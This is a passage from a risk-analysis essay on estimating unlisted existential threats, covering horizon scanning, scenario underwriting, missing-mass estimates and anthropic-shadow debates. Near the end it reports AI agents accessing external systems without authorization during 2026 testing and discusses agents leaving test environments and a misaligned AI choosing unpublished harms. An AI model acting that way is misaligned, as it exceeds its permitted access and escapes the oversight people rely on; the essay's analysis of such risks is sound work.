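Torres argues that human cognitive limits should lead people to raise their estimates of the probability of annihilation, "whatever they happen to be". A brain can know about something only if it can form the concept of it. A chipmunk cannot form the concept of an electron, and it is equally unaware of supernovae and gamma-ray bursts that could kill it. Human brains also evolved, so humans probably cannot conceive of some parts of the world, and some of those parts may be deadly. Torres adds that humanity's long survival is no reassurance, because nobody would be here to notice if such a danger had already struck.

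The premise about human brains is less well supported than it seems. Torres illustrates the limits of the mind with quantum physics, some of whose ideas people grasp mathematically but not conceptually. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply to a similar argument by the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks humans cannot solve certain problems, such as how the brain produces consciousness. They distinguish having a true theory from grasping it intuitively. Perhaps nobody can picture a particle in two places at once, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave.

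The office needs only a true theory, because it can issue a warning from a correct prediction without a mental picture of the threat. Comparing people to chipmunks probably understates what people can find out, since chipmunks have no mathematics or instruments. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they have not shown that the human mind can represent everything, so unknowable threats remain possible.

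Even if inconceivable hazards exist, the risk estimate should not necessarily go up. People who cannot conceive of some hazards may also be unable to conceive of some protections. A chipmunk, for example, does not know about gamma rays or that the atmosphere blocks them. We cannot tell from cognitive limits alone which kind of ignorance matters more.

Unknown protections matter less for hazards with a long record, such as asteroid impacts, than for nuclear war. The number of craters on Earth already reflects whatever has shielded the planet, so an undiscovered shield would be no reason to lower the impact estimate further. Analysts have no record of all-out nuclear wars, so they must reason about escalation and recovery. If they have overlooked something that would help survivors rebuild, their estimate is too high.

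The office may also have counted unknowable threats already. Suppose its estimates for named threats add up to 10 percent, and its catch-all estimate is 5 percent, which includes an allowance for dangers beyond human understanding. If the staff read Torres and raised the total from 15 to 17 percent, they would count those dangers twice. An office that had left the catch-all blank would have a better reason to raise its total.

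Torres's rule also cannot apply to every estimate. If human cognitive limits make every estimate too low, the raised estimate is also too low, and the analyst would have to keep raising it forever. The sensible version of the rule is to raise the estimate once to allow for unknowable threats. Torres gives no figure for how large that allowance should be.

### Several catastrophes at once

Torres also thinks that several risks striking together are more likely than one striking alone. To test this, take two risks, A and B, that each have a 10 percent chance of happening this century, and let *c* be the chance that B happens if A does. The chance of both is 0.1*c*. The chance of exactly one is 0.1 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.1*c*, or 0.2 − 0.2*c*. Both together are therefore more likely than one alone only if

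0.1*c* > 0.2 − 0.2*c*, which means *c* > 2/3.

| Chance of B if A happens | Chance of both | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (independent) | 1 percent | 18 percent |
| 30 percent | 3 percent | 14 percent |
| 67 percent | 6.7 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 percent | 2 percent |

One catastrophe would have to raise the chance of the other from 10 percent to more than 67 percent. Torres gives no evidence that any real pair is so closely linked.

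The claim can hold without any link between the risks if there are enough of them. With 13 independent risks of 10 percent each, the chance that two or more happen during the century is about 38 percent, slightly above the 37 percent chance of exactly one. But the chance of at least one would then be about 75 percent, far higher than in the office's example. Two disasters in the same century may also be too far apart in time to make each other worse.

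Torres argues more convincingly that disasters can do more harm in combination than the sum of what each would do alone. In one of the essay's examples, severe biodiversity loss would kill 1 billion people by itself and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would kill 2 billion, but together they would push the global ecosystem past a critical threshold and kill 6 billion. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two disasters that humanity could survive separately might together cause a permanent collapse.

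The office can include this on its nuclear line. Suppose the chance of war is 10 percent, and the chance that it leads to permanent collapse is 1 percent in a healthy world but 10 percent in one with badly damaged ecosystems. An analyst who assumes a healthy world gets 0.1 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that ecosystems are badly damaged when war comes, the correct figure is

0.10 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.0028, or 0.28 percent.

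The combination nearly triples the estimate, and the office needs no new line for it.

It is therefore doubtful that combinations of named risks are unknown unknowns. A computer could quickly list all 4,083 combinations of two or more of Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks. Researchers have probably never studied most of these individually, but that makes them neglected known unknowns. An interaction between two named risks can still be an unknown unknown if it works by a mechanism that nobody has imagined.

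Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, says analysts can assess such combinations in advance. Her paper *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012) distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. A "perfect storm" mainly involves chance, because it consists of rare but known events that happen together. In *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), a Stanford press release about her research, she cites the Fukushima nuclear plant, which a tsunami struck in 2011. The plant's designers had ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that produced similar waves.

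Her argument holds only if people have already observed both the events and the links between them. Nobody has observed how a nuclear war would interact with a collapsing ecosystem, so although the office can name that combination, its estimate would be much less reliable than an engineer's estimate of a flood.

### Black swans and events nobody can imagine

The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for a highly unexpected event that has large consequences and that people explain away afterward. Black swans were familiar to people in Australia, but Europeans had seen only white ones. When the Dutch skipper Antony Caen reported black swans in Australia in 1636, people at home were skeptical, and it took more than 60 years for another Dutch sailor to bring some back.

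Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) regard Rumsfeld's categories as more fundamental than the black swan. Terje Aven, a professor of risk analysis, combines the two ideas. His *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge or beliefs. This includes unknown unknowns, "unknown knowns" (events that others know about but the analyst does not), and events that people do not expect because they have judged the probability negligible. Žižek uses "unknown knowns" differently, for things people pretend not to know.

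| Why the threat surprises the office | Torres's term | Aven's term | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else knows about it | Person-relative | Unknown known | Consult more widely |
| Nobody has discovered it yet | Knowledge-relative | Unknown unknown | Research and monitoring |
| No human can understand it | Mind-relative | None of its own | General preparation |
| The office considered it and dismissed it | None | Judged negligible | Check the assumptions |

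Unlike Bostrom's typology, Aven's scheme therefore has a category for dismissed hazards. That category would cover both early warnings about carbon dioxide and the supervolcanoes that Bostrom left off his list of bangs.

*Black Swans* (2017), a report by the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association to which Aven contributed, explains how a dismissed hazard can still surprise an analyst. It writes the probability of an event A as P(A|K), where K is the analyst's background knowledge, including any assumptions. An analyst might call an accident almost impossible on the assumption that workers will follow a safety procedure, but the low estimate offers no protection if they don't follow it. For each hazard it dismisses, the office should check which assumption would have to fail for the hazard to matter.

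In the same press release, Paté-Cornell warns that people in business and government use the term "black swan" to excuse poor planning. She thinks true black swans are extremely rare because most new hazards give some warning, and she offers AIDS as one of the few examples. That is a good reason to watch for warning signs, but the warnings from earlier industrial accidents or disease outbreaks may not resemble those from a technology nobody has invented.

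Two Oxford mathematicians have tried to prove that unimaginable events must happen. Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, write φ(x) for "event x occurs", χ(x) for "somebody can imagine x" and x < y for "y has greater consequences than x". They make two assumptions:

- The "Horatio principle": ∃x (φ(x) ∧ ∀y (x < y → ¬χ(y))). Some event occurs that is so bad that nobody can imagine a worse one.
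- "Murphy's law": ∀x (φ(x) → ∃y (φ(y) ∧ x < y)). For every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs.

The proof starts from the event in the Horatio principle. By Murphy's law, something worse also occurs, and by the Horatio principle nobody can imagine it. Santoli and Siebenbrunner conclude that no computational model of decision-making can take account of everything that happens.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions are open to doubt. The paper supports the Horatio principle with Alan Turing's result that no general method can determine whether every computer program will eventually finish, and acknowledges that this does not fully establish it. Murphy's law is harder to accept. It requires an endless series of worse and worse events, but if only a finite number of events happen before 2126, there must be at least one that no other is worse than. The proof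 therefore does not apply to the office's century unless infinitely many events fit into it. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem gives neither the probability of an unimaginable event nor a date by which one must occur.

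## Searching for missing threats and judging when the search is complete

The office can search for threats that somebody could name, even if some events are unimaginable. Staff who only reread their own list are unlikely to spot the gaps, since people given incomplete lists in experiments noticed only a small part of what was missing. Analysts therefore use set procedures to find threats they have missed.

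### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new developments. The organizers usually collect suggestions from many people and ask a panel to rank them. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the 17th round of an annual scan for developments that could help or harm wildlife:

1. Each of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers submitted two to five little-known issues that might matter in the next five to ten years. They consulted about 700 other people and produced 96 submissions.
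2. The organizers removed six submissions as out of scope and merged some duplicates, which left 88 issues.
3. Each panelist privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and possible impact. Panelists received the list in one of three different orders, so that the same issues did not always suffer from tired scoring.
4. The organizers kept the highest-ranked issues, dropped two that most panelists had already heard of, and arrived at 35 for discussion.
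5. Panelists studied four or five issues that they had not submitted themselves, debated all 35 at a workshop and scored them again. The 15 with the highest median ranks made the published list.

One of the 15 is "mirror life", cells built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which might evade the immune system. Another is the rise in the saltiness of the Southern Ocean's surface water since 2015, although models had projected that it would become fresher. Satellites had already recorded this change, so the panel only had to notice it.

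The office could copy the private scoring, which makes it harder for a senior panelist to sway the rest, but it should not copy the filtering. The conservation panel discards familiar and low-ranked issues because it wants a short list of novel ones, whereas the office needs every threat that could add to the total. The office should keep every submission that describes a possible existential catastrophe, even those that most of the panel thinks unlikely. It would also have to repeat the scan, because ten years is only a tenth of the period it must cover.

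### How often past scans were right

*Ten Years On*, a review by the conservation scan's own organizers, followed up the 15 issues that the first panel chose in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. If a moderate effect counts as a hit, the panel was right about 11 of 15, or 73 percent. That figure does not account for important developments that the panel missed, which would matter more to the office.

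In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), Simpson, Hyde and colleagues came closer to measuring misses. They studied Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the health service about new medical technologies, and treated its predictions like diagnostic test results. Experts judged each technology's actual impact three to five years later.

| Measure | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
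|---|---|---|
| Share of important technologies that the center flagged | 71 percent | 36 to 92 percent |
| Share of unimportant technologies that it passed over | 73 percent | 64 to 80 percent |
| Share of flagged technologies that proved important | 14 percent | 6 to 30 percent |
| Share of unflagged technologies that proved unimportant | 98 percent | 92 to 99 percent |

These results imply that only about 6 in 100 technologies proved important. The center would have flagged about 4 of those 6, along with about 25 of the other 94. Someone who dismissed every technology would have been right 94 percent of the time, so the 98 percent in the last row is less impressive than it looks. If the office's scan had this record, it would have to investigate about seven candidates for each one that mattered. That might be worthwhile where the stakes are existential. But the center could make predictions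 only about technologies it had heard of, so the 71 percent excludes any it missed altogether.

Successful warnings can also look like mistakes. Simpson and colleagues point out that an early warning system may reduce a technology's impact, and is partly meant to. The conservation panel warned in 2016 about unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, and an international agreement has prevented it since 2021. Sutherland and colleagues say they cannot tell whether including an issue in a scan changes what happens to it.

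Loose matching causes the opposite error. The 2016 panel also listed artificial superintelligence, and the ten-year review describes rapid progress on that issue, but its examples are ordinary uses of AI, such as identifying species and processing sound recordings. Only a generous scorer would count that as a hit.

Nobody can calculate a hit rate of this kind for scans of existential threats, because no existential catastrophe has occurred. The conservation and health results show that panels can identify some important developments a few years ahead, but it is unknown whether they can do so a century ahead.

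### The premortem

In a premortem, a group assumes that a plan has already failed, and each member writes down an explanation. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method for business projects. The office could ask its panel to imagine that the year is 2126, that civilization collapsed permanently in the 2090s, and that none of the four named causes was responsible. Members would write their explanations alone before anyone spoke.

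Under this assumption, people no longer judge whether a collapse will happen, a question they may prefer to answer reassuringly, and only have to explain how. It also lets a junior analyst who doubts the list describe a gap without seeming to attack colleagues. The office could run the exercise once for each of Bostrom's four kinds of outcome, since sudden extinction and a slow loss of everything people value call for different explanations.

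A premortem always produces explanations because participants are told to give them. A panel would explain a collapse in the 2090s just as readily if the true risk from unlisted causes were close to zero. The office should therefore treat the answers as possible causes to investigate, and not judge probability by how many there are or how vivid they seem.

### Looking for blanks in a table

Scans and premortems depend on what comes to mind. A more mechanical method is to list the features threats can have and examine combinations nobody has considered. An analyst could do this with Avin and colleagues' grid. Sinclair-Desgagné develops a version of this method using Formal Concept Analysis, a branch of mathematics that organizes tables of objects and their attributes.

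Suppose an office had made this small table in 1950:

| | Destroys cities directly | Spreads radioactive fallout | Dims sunlight worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | × | × | |
| Large volcanic eruption | × | | × |
| Nuclear reactor accident | | × | |

A "concept" pairs a group of objects with a group of attributes, where the objects are all those that share the attributes and the attributes are all those that the objects share. Nuclear war and reactor accidents form a concept with fallout. The analyst then makes a negative table by marking every blank cell and clearing the marked ones. There, nuclear war and reactor accidents form a concept with "dims sunlight worldwide", because in 1950 neither was marked for that attribute in the original table.

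The analyst next checks whether any of the missing links in each group could be real. A nuclear war could dim the sun because burning cities produce smoke, whereas a reactor accident has no obvious way to do so. Nuclear winter therefore belonged in the blank cell in the first row. Sinclair-Desgagné calls a pair like nuclear war and a dimmed sun a "seed", a combination of known objects and known attributes that turns out to be part of a later discovery.

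He proves that if a discovery links an object and an attribute that are both already in the table, at least one seed exists, and that every seed is a blank cell. This is nearly true by definition, since a new link is one that nobody had marked before. The theorem does not identify which blanks matter. The 1950 table has four, and the other three are a volcanic eruption that spreads fallout, a reactor accident that flattens cities, and a reactor accident that darkens the sky. A more realistic table with 30 objects and 20 attributes would have 600 cells, most of them probably blank.

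Analysts can also find the right empty cell and fill it in incorrectly. American scientists in the 1950s considered whether dust from nuclear explosions would dim the sun and judged the effect small, but they overlooked the smoke. An analyst who filled in the cell with their answer would have closed the question about 25 years too early.

The method is weakest when the threat involves something new, because the table has no row for it. In Sinclair-Desgagné's illustration, a discovery adds six links to the table, and only one connects an object and an attribute that were already there. Investigating that link could lead to some of the others, but he says it is not yet known whether the procedure is useful in practice. The office can use the method in a spreadsheet, at little cost, to generate questions for specialists.

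### Writing scenarios and estimating their probability

A scenario is a detailed story about how a catastrophe could unfold. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting, the work of estimating how likely a loss is and how large it would be. They have in mind frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Their process has six steps:

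1. An agency writes a story about an AI catastrophe that has not happened.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed catastrophes into a single estimate of risk.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimate.
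6. It writes another story, and the cycle begins again.

A scenario sets out who acts, what happens and in what order. Ideally it also includes a point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The authorities could have intervened when the terrorist asked the AI system for the design. A scenario can therefore be useful to a government even if nobody trusts the probability attached to it.

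Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a probability near zero. They take the idea from the US government's terrorism insurance program, which asks insurers to estimate losses from attacks that have never occurred. One request describes a car bomb that scatters radioactive cesium in Atlanta and specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive, the time of day and the wind.

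That precedent supports only half of the second step. The Atlanta request covers how much insurers would lose, but not how likely the attack is. The office needs the probability far more than the loss, because it already knows that an existential catastrophe would be as bad as anything on its list. A detailed story also makes the probability harder to interpret. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is practically zero, so underwriters must decide what wider class of attacks the story represents. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter for that judgment.

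Their mathematical results concern a model of the process. Suppose a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, so that the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst who never writes scenarios might still think of this type with probability π. Compared with someone who does write them, that analyst's estimate is off on average by

(π − 1)λξ.

If the catastrophe happens once a century, costs $100 billion, and the analyst has a 30 percent chance of thinking of it, the analysis will underestimate annual losses by an average of $700 million (0.7 × 0.01 × $100 billion).

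The formula gives the size of the error from leaving out a real risk. It assumes that the stories describe real risks and that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overrated dramatic stories, each new dramatic story could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues address this danger separately, relying on the underwriters' skepticism to contain it. They report no trial of the process and say the best way to learn whether it has any value is to run it.

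The process also gives no figure for the catch-all, because each new story in the model moves one catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined group without showing how many remain unimagined. The paper warns that people who speculate regularly may grow overconfident and underestimate what is left. It adds that an AI system whose goals conflict with ours might choose a harmful action precisely because no published story describes it. It suggests keeping some stories private, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

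Under the model's stopping rule, the agency should write another story as long as the cost does not exceed the expected gain in accuracy, preparedness and future options. To apply this rule, it would have to put a value on a story that nobody has thought of yet.

### The chance that the next nomination is new

A simpler guide to stopping comes from counting how often panelists repeat one another. If a new panelist names only threats already on the list, more of the same questioning will probably add little. The mathematician Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good turned this intuition into an estimate, which Good published in 1953. It gives the missing mass, the probability that the next item drawn from a source will be of a kind not yet seen:

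missing mass ≈ *n*₁ / *N*.

Here *N* is the total number of nominations, counting repeats, and *n*₁ is the number of threats nominated exactly once. Suppose the office's panel makes 120 nominations and 12 threats are nominated only once. The chance that the next nomination is for a new threat is about 12/120, or 10 percent.

This works because a nomination chosen at random from the 120 can stand in for the next one. If it had come last, it would have been new only if nobody else had made it. That is true of 12 of the 120, so it has a 10 percent chance of being new, and the next nomination should have about the same chance.

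| Panel | Nominations | Made only once | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's panel | 120 | 12 | 10 percent |
| 2026 conservation scan | 90 | 84 | 93 percent |
| Specialists who all repeat the same ten threats | 120 | 0 | 0 percent |

The second row comes from the numbers that Sutherland and colleagues report. Of their 96 submissions, 90 were within scope. The organizers merged three pairs of similar submissions, and the other 84 each raised a different issue. Another submission would therefore almost certainly have been new, even after 26 panelists had consulted about 700 people. This is partly because the instructions asked for issues that few people knew about. A panel told to name the most dangerous threats would produce many more duplicates.

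The result also depends on how finely the organizers sort the nominations. The missing mass will be high if they count every route to an AI catastrophe separately, because many nominations will then be unique, and low if they record them all as "AI". The office should set its rule for merging nominations before it counts them.

The 10 percent describes what panelists nominate, not the chance of a disaster from an unlisted cause. The specialists in the last row have a missing mass of zero because they all think alike, which doesn't make the world safer. If 12 members of another panel each added a different absurd threat, the missing mass would rise, but the danger would stay the same. To estimate the chance of a new kind of existential catastrophe this way, an analyst would need a record of past existential catastrophes, including some kinds that had happened only once, and no such record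 exists.

The estimate also assumes that panelists answer independently and that the next panelist resembles the others. Discussion before the nominations breaks the first assumption. AI could break it too, and panelists had used AI to prepare two of the issues in the 2026 conservation scan. If most of a panel asked the same AI system for ideas, repeats would become common and the search would look complete long before it was.

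The office can use the missing mass, with care, to decide when to change its source of ideas. At 10 percent, it can expect about one new threat from the next ten nominations, which is probably worth the effort. If the figure falls to 1 or 2 percent, the staff should bring in people from other professions and countries and count their nominations separately. Many new threats from the second group would mean that only the first had run out of ideas. If several very different groups in turn add almost nothing, the office has a reasonable case for stopping, although its list will still lack any threats that none of them could think of.

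### Checking earlier lists against events in 2026

The office can use recent events as a small test of existing threat lists. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had accessed external computer systems without authorization during testing. None of these incidents was an existential catastrophe, but the office can check whether earlier lists included this kind of event.

In broad terms they had, since writers on AI had debated for decades whether people could keep a capable system confined. In December 2025 Carpenter and colleagues included autonomous systems acting unpredictably outside human oversight among the dangers of frontier AI. They also gave four more specific classes of catastrophe as examples: disruption of critical infrastructure, failures in energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. They did not mention a safety test as the starting point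 for any of the four.

The incidents therefore belong on the office's AI line and give no reason to raise the figure for "everything else". They also show that a broad heading may not help much. A laboratory would not have learned from the words "acts outside human oversight" to check whether its test systems could reach the internet, but a scenario about an agent leaving its test environment would have led it directly to that question.

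Broad headings also make a list look better than it is, because almost any accident with an AI system would fit under "acts outside human oversight". For each threat it names, the office should write down in advance what kind of event would count, so that its successors don't have to decide how loosely to interpret the list when they score it.

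## Estimating the remainder from humanity's record of survival

However well the office searches, some threats will be missing from its list. It can still put an upper limit on the risk from the natural ones, because humans have survived them for at least 200,000 years. A large enough asteroid would have wiped people out whether or not they knew what asteroids were, and so would an equally deadly process in the Sun or the oceans that nobody has discovered yet.

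### The limit on natural extinction

Suppose natural causes of every kind add up to a constant chance *r* of human extinction each year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row is 1 − *r* multiplied by itself 200,000 times. For small values of *r* this is almost exactly

exp(−200,000*r*),

where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this formula to find which rates are too high to fit the record. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, 200,000*r* is about 14.3, and the chance of lasting this long is about 1 in 1.6 million. At 1 in 87,000 it is about 2.3, and the chance is 1 in 10. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

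Over a century these rates come to about 0.7 percent and 0.1 percent. The limits tighten if the record starts earlier:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Probable limit per century | Near-certain limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 0.07 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04 percent | 0.2 percent |
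| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01 percent | 0.07 percent |

These are upper limits, and the office shouldn't enter them as estimates. An estimate also needs a prior, the probabilities an analyst gives to different rates before looking at the record. If the staff began by treating all rates as equally plausible, they would now give a 10 percent chance to a rate above 1 in 87,000 a year. Their average estimate would be 1 in 200,000 a year, or 0.05 percent a century.

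Other evidence is consistent with these limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below 1 in 87,000 a year. After a correction for gaps in the fossil record, the median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years. The geological record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more common, by one estimate occurring every 17,000 years, in which case humans have lived through about a dozen. The worst eruption of the past 2 million years came 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

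The office can therefore move unforeseen natural threats from "everything else" to the natural hazards line and cap that whole line at 0.7 percent. If it still enters 5 percent for unforeseen threats, nearly all of that must come from human activity.

However, the limit covers only extinction, not permanent collapse. For most of those 200,000 years people lived by hunting and gathering, so they had no farms, cities or power grids to lose. A natural disaster they survived might bring down a civilization that depends on such things, and their survival is no evidence that it would recover. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites risk researcher Seth Baum's related warning that the estimate ignores how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern society.

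Disease is the clearest example, because of modern travel, but the record is still some help. For natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have raised the risk to at least 14 times the highest rate the record allows. Anyone who believes the risk is that high can be asked what caused such an increase.

### The anthropic shadow

A species' record of survival is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. If deadly eruptions struck a hundred planets and the inhabitants of only one survived, their scientists would find no fatal eruption in its past, and neither would scientists on a planet that was never in danger.

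Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes risk estimates based on past disasters too low. In their example, a huge eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, and humans survive in 5 of the other 50. That leaves 55 histories with people in them, and 5 of those, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher. The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier, and they conclude that "we should have no confidence" in history-based estimates for events that nobody could survive.

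They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the disasters that nobody could be around to observe, and they see a possible sign of it in the ages of craters. Earth has no very large recent craters, and the one clear exception to the pattern, Chicxulub in Mexico, is about 65 million years old. But very large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would probably contain none even without a selection effect.

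Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about eruptions but argues that it is applied to the wrong question. The arithmetic shows what survivors should expect to find in the record if they already know that the chance is 1 in 2, whereas an analyst has to estimate an unknown chance from the record.

To see the difference, suppose the record covers 11 periods of a million years and contains exactly one eruption, which people survived. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, the probability of that record is

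11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 1/10 = 0.05 percent.

If the chance is 1 in 11, the probability is

11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 1/10 = 3.9 percent.

The record is therefore about 72 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 11, the same frequency a naive analyst would have estimated from it. The 1/10 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both lines and cancels out. According to Thomas, a long past without a fatal disaster is itself evidence that such disasters are rare, and the shadow argument leaves this out.

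Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that we could not have observed anything except our own survival. Thomas compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. Someone who looks for ten 100-year-olds on the diet learns almost nothing about it from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. To decide which case is closer to ours, Thomas imagines a scientist on Mars, safe from extinction, who finds that people on Earth have survived. She could have found a dead planet, so she can clearly count their survival as evidence that the Earth is fairly safe. A scientist on Earth has all the same facts about eruptions and survivors, and differs only in knowing that she is the one on Earth, which gives no information about volcanoes.

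The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* rejects a version of the shadow argument that some people apply to the Cold War, which says that getting through it without a nuclear war proves nothing, since nobody would be here to discuss it otherwise. One test the post mentions is to imagine a universe containing 100 worlds with a low nuclear risk and 100 with a high one. If people survive on 90 of the low-risk worlds and 10 of the high-risk worlds, then 90 percent of surviving worlds had a low risk. Someone who knows only that their own world survived should think it was probably a low-risk world.

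The dispute isn't entirely settled, because Thomas's argument depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world. He assumes, and accepts that this is controversial, that in ordinary situations they should match their expectations to known chances without first asking how many observers each outcome would produce. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects more generally that the same problem arises with any set of things that an uncertain process has selected, not just observers.

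The office need not take sides, because the shadow would hardly change its limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested what happens if humans could not study their own past until some further step had occurred, such as the origin of language or science. If that step happens at random, the near-certain limit rises from 0.7 to at most 0.8 percent a century and the probable one from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The change is small because humans have a long past. In a very dangerous world, most species would die out early, and the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast and so have a short past.

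The limit fails only if science always needs about 200,000 years to develop and can never come sooner. In that case every species able to ask the question would have survived that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks that even this case causes no trouble. The chance that humans survive for 200,000 years and also develop science by then is

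exp(−200,000*r*) × (the chance that science develops in that time, if humans survive).

The second factor does not depend on *r*, so it does not affect comparisons between rates, and the original limits are unchanged.

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) draws a more worrying conclusion from the anthropic shadow. If humanity has survived by luck, a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action might be enough to trigger it. The paper's main example is runaway global warming. If this were right, the figure for unforeseen human-caused threats would have to rise. However, the argument holds only if the shadow is real and large. Checking directly whether a natural system is close to a tipping point is a better use of the office's time.

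### A limit from the age of the Earth

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) look for evidence undistorted by selection effects. For most cosmic dangers, they look at other planets. If some process turned planets into black holes or lumps of exotic matter, it would probably have struck one of Earth's neighbors in the past 4.6 billion years, and people would still be here to notice.

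The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere, so the two authors estimate its frequency from when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, it would have destroyed most regions of space early on, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that vacuum decay is rare. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they calculate with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once every 1.1 billion years on average, which is a chance of less than about 1 in 11 million per century.

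Adrian Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a mistake in the original version of Tegmark and Bostrom's argument. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If planets face a constant danger from the day they form, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for intelligent life to appear, so the formation date doesn't show how large the danger is. The argument works only for a catastrophe that would also stop planets from forming afterward, such as vacuum decay. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for pointing out loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

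If Thomas is right about selection effects, this detour was unnecessary. He notes that vacuum decay has not reached us in 13.7 billion years, which implies a rate of at most one event per 4.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence. This is a stronger limit than the one per 2.5 billion years derived from the formation date. Either rate is too low to affect the office's table. The method also cannot replace the human record, because it covers only events that would permanently sterilize a planet. A disease that killed every human but spared other species would not count.

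### Why the record does not cover new technology

The survival limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. Early humans had no nuclear weapons, so their survival is no evidence about whether we can survive such weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for which Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at one in three or higher. Using the lower figure, if only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the chance of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate that the record allows.

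This gap is serious because ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think technologies not yet developed may plausibly be the greatest direct risk of human extinction. A machine first built in 2070, for example, has no safety record in 2026.

Particle accelerators are a partial exception, because cosmic rays have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years with far more energy than any accelerator can produce. If collisions of this kind could destroy the Earth, they would already have happened naturally. Tegmark and Bostrom assume that they happen in nature at least 1,000 times as often as in accelerators, and arrive at a limit of 1 in a trillion per year for accelerator disasters. Kent replies that under the most cautious assumptions the factor is only 10, and that even 1 in a trillion is not obviously acceptable when the stakes include all future generations. The office can't make this argument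 for most new technologies. Before it accepts the argument for a new experiment, it should ask where the same thing has already happened in nature, how often, and under what conditions.

### Laplace's rule and the years since 1945

The obvious alternative is to count only the years in which humanity has had the power to destroy itself. From the first atomic bomb in 1945 to 2026 there are 81 years without an existential catastrophe. A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a count into a forecast:

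1. Let *p* be the unknown chance of catastrophe in a year. As *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, Laplace began with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. After *n* safe years, values of *p* that make such a run likely gain weight. The chance that the next year is also safe works out as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 81 years that is 82/83.
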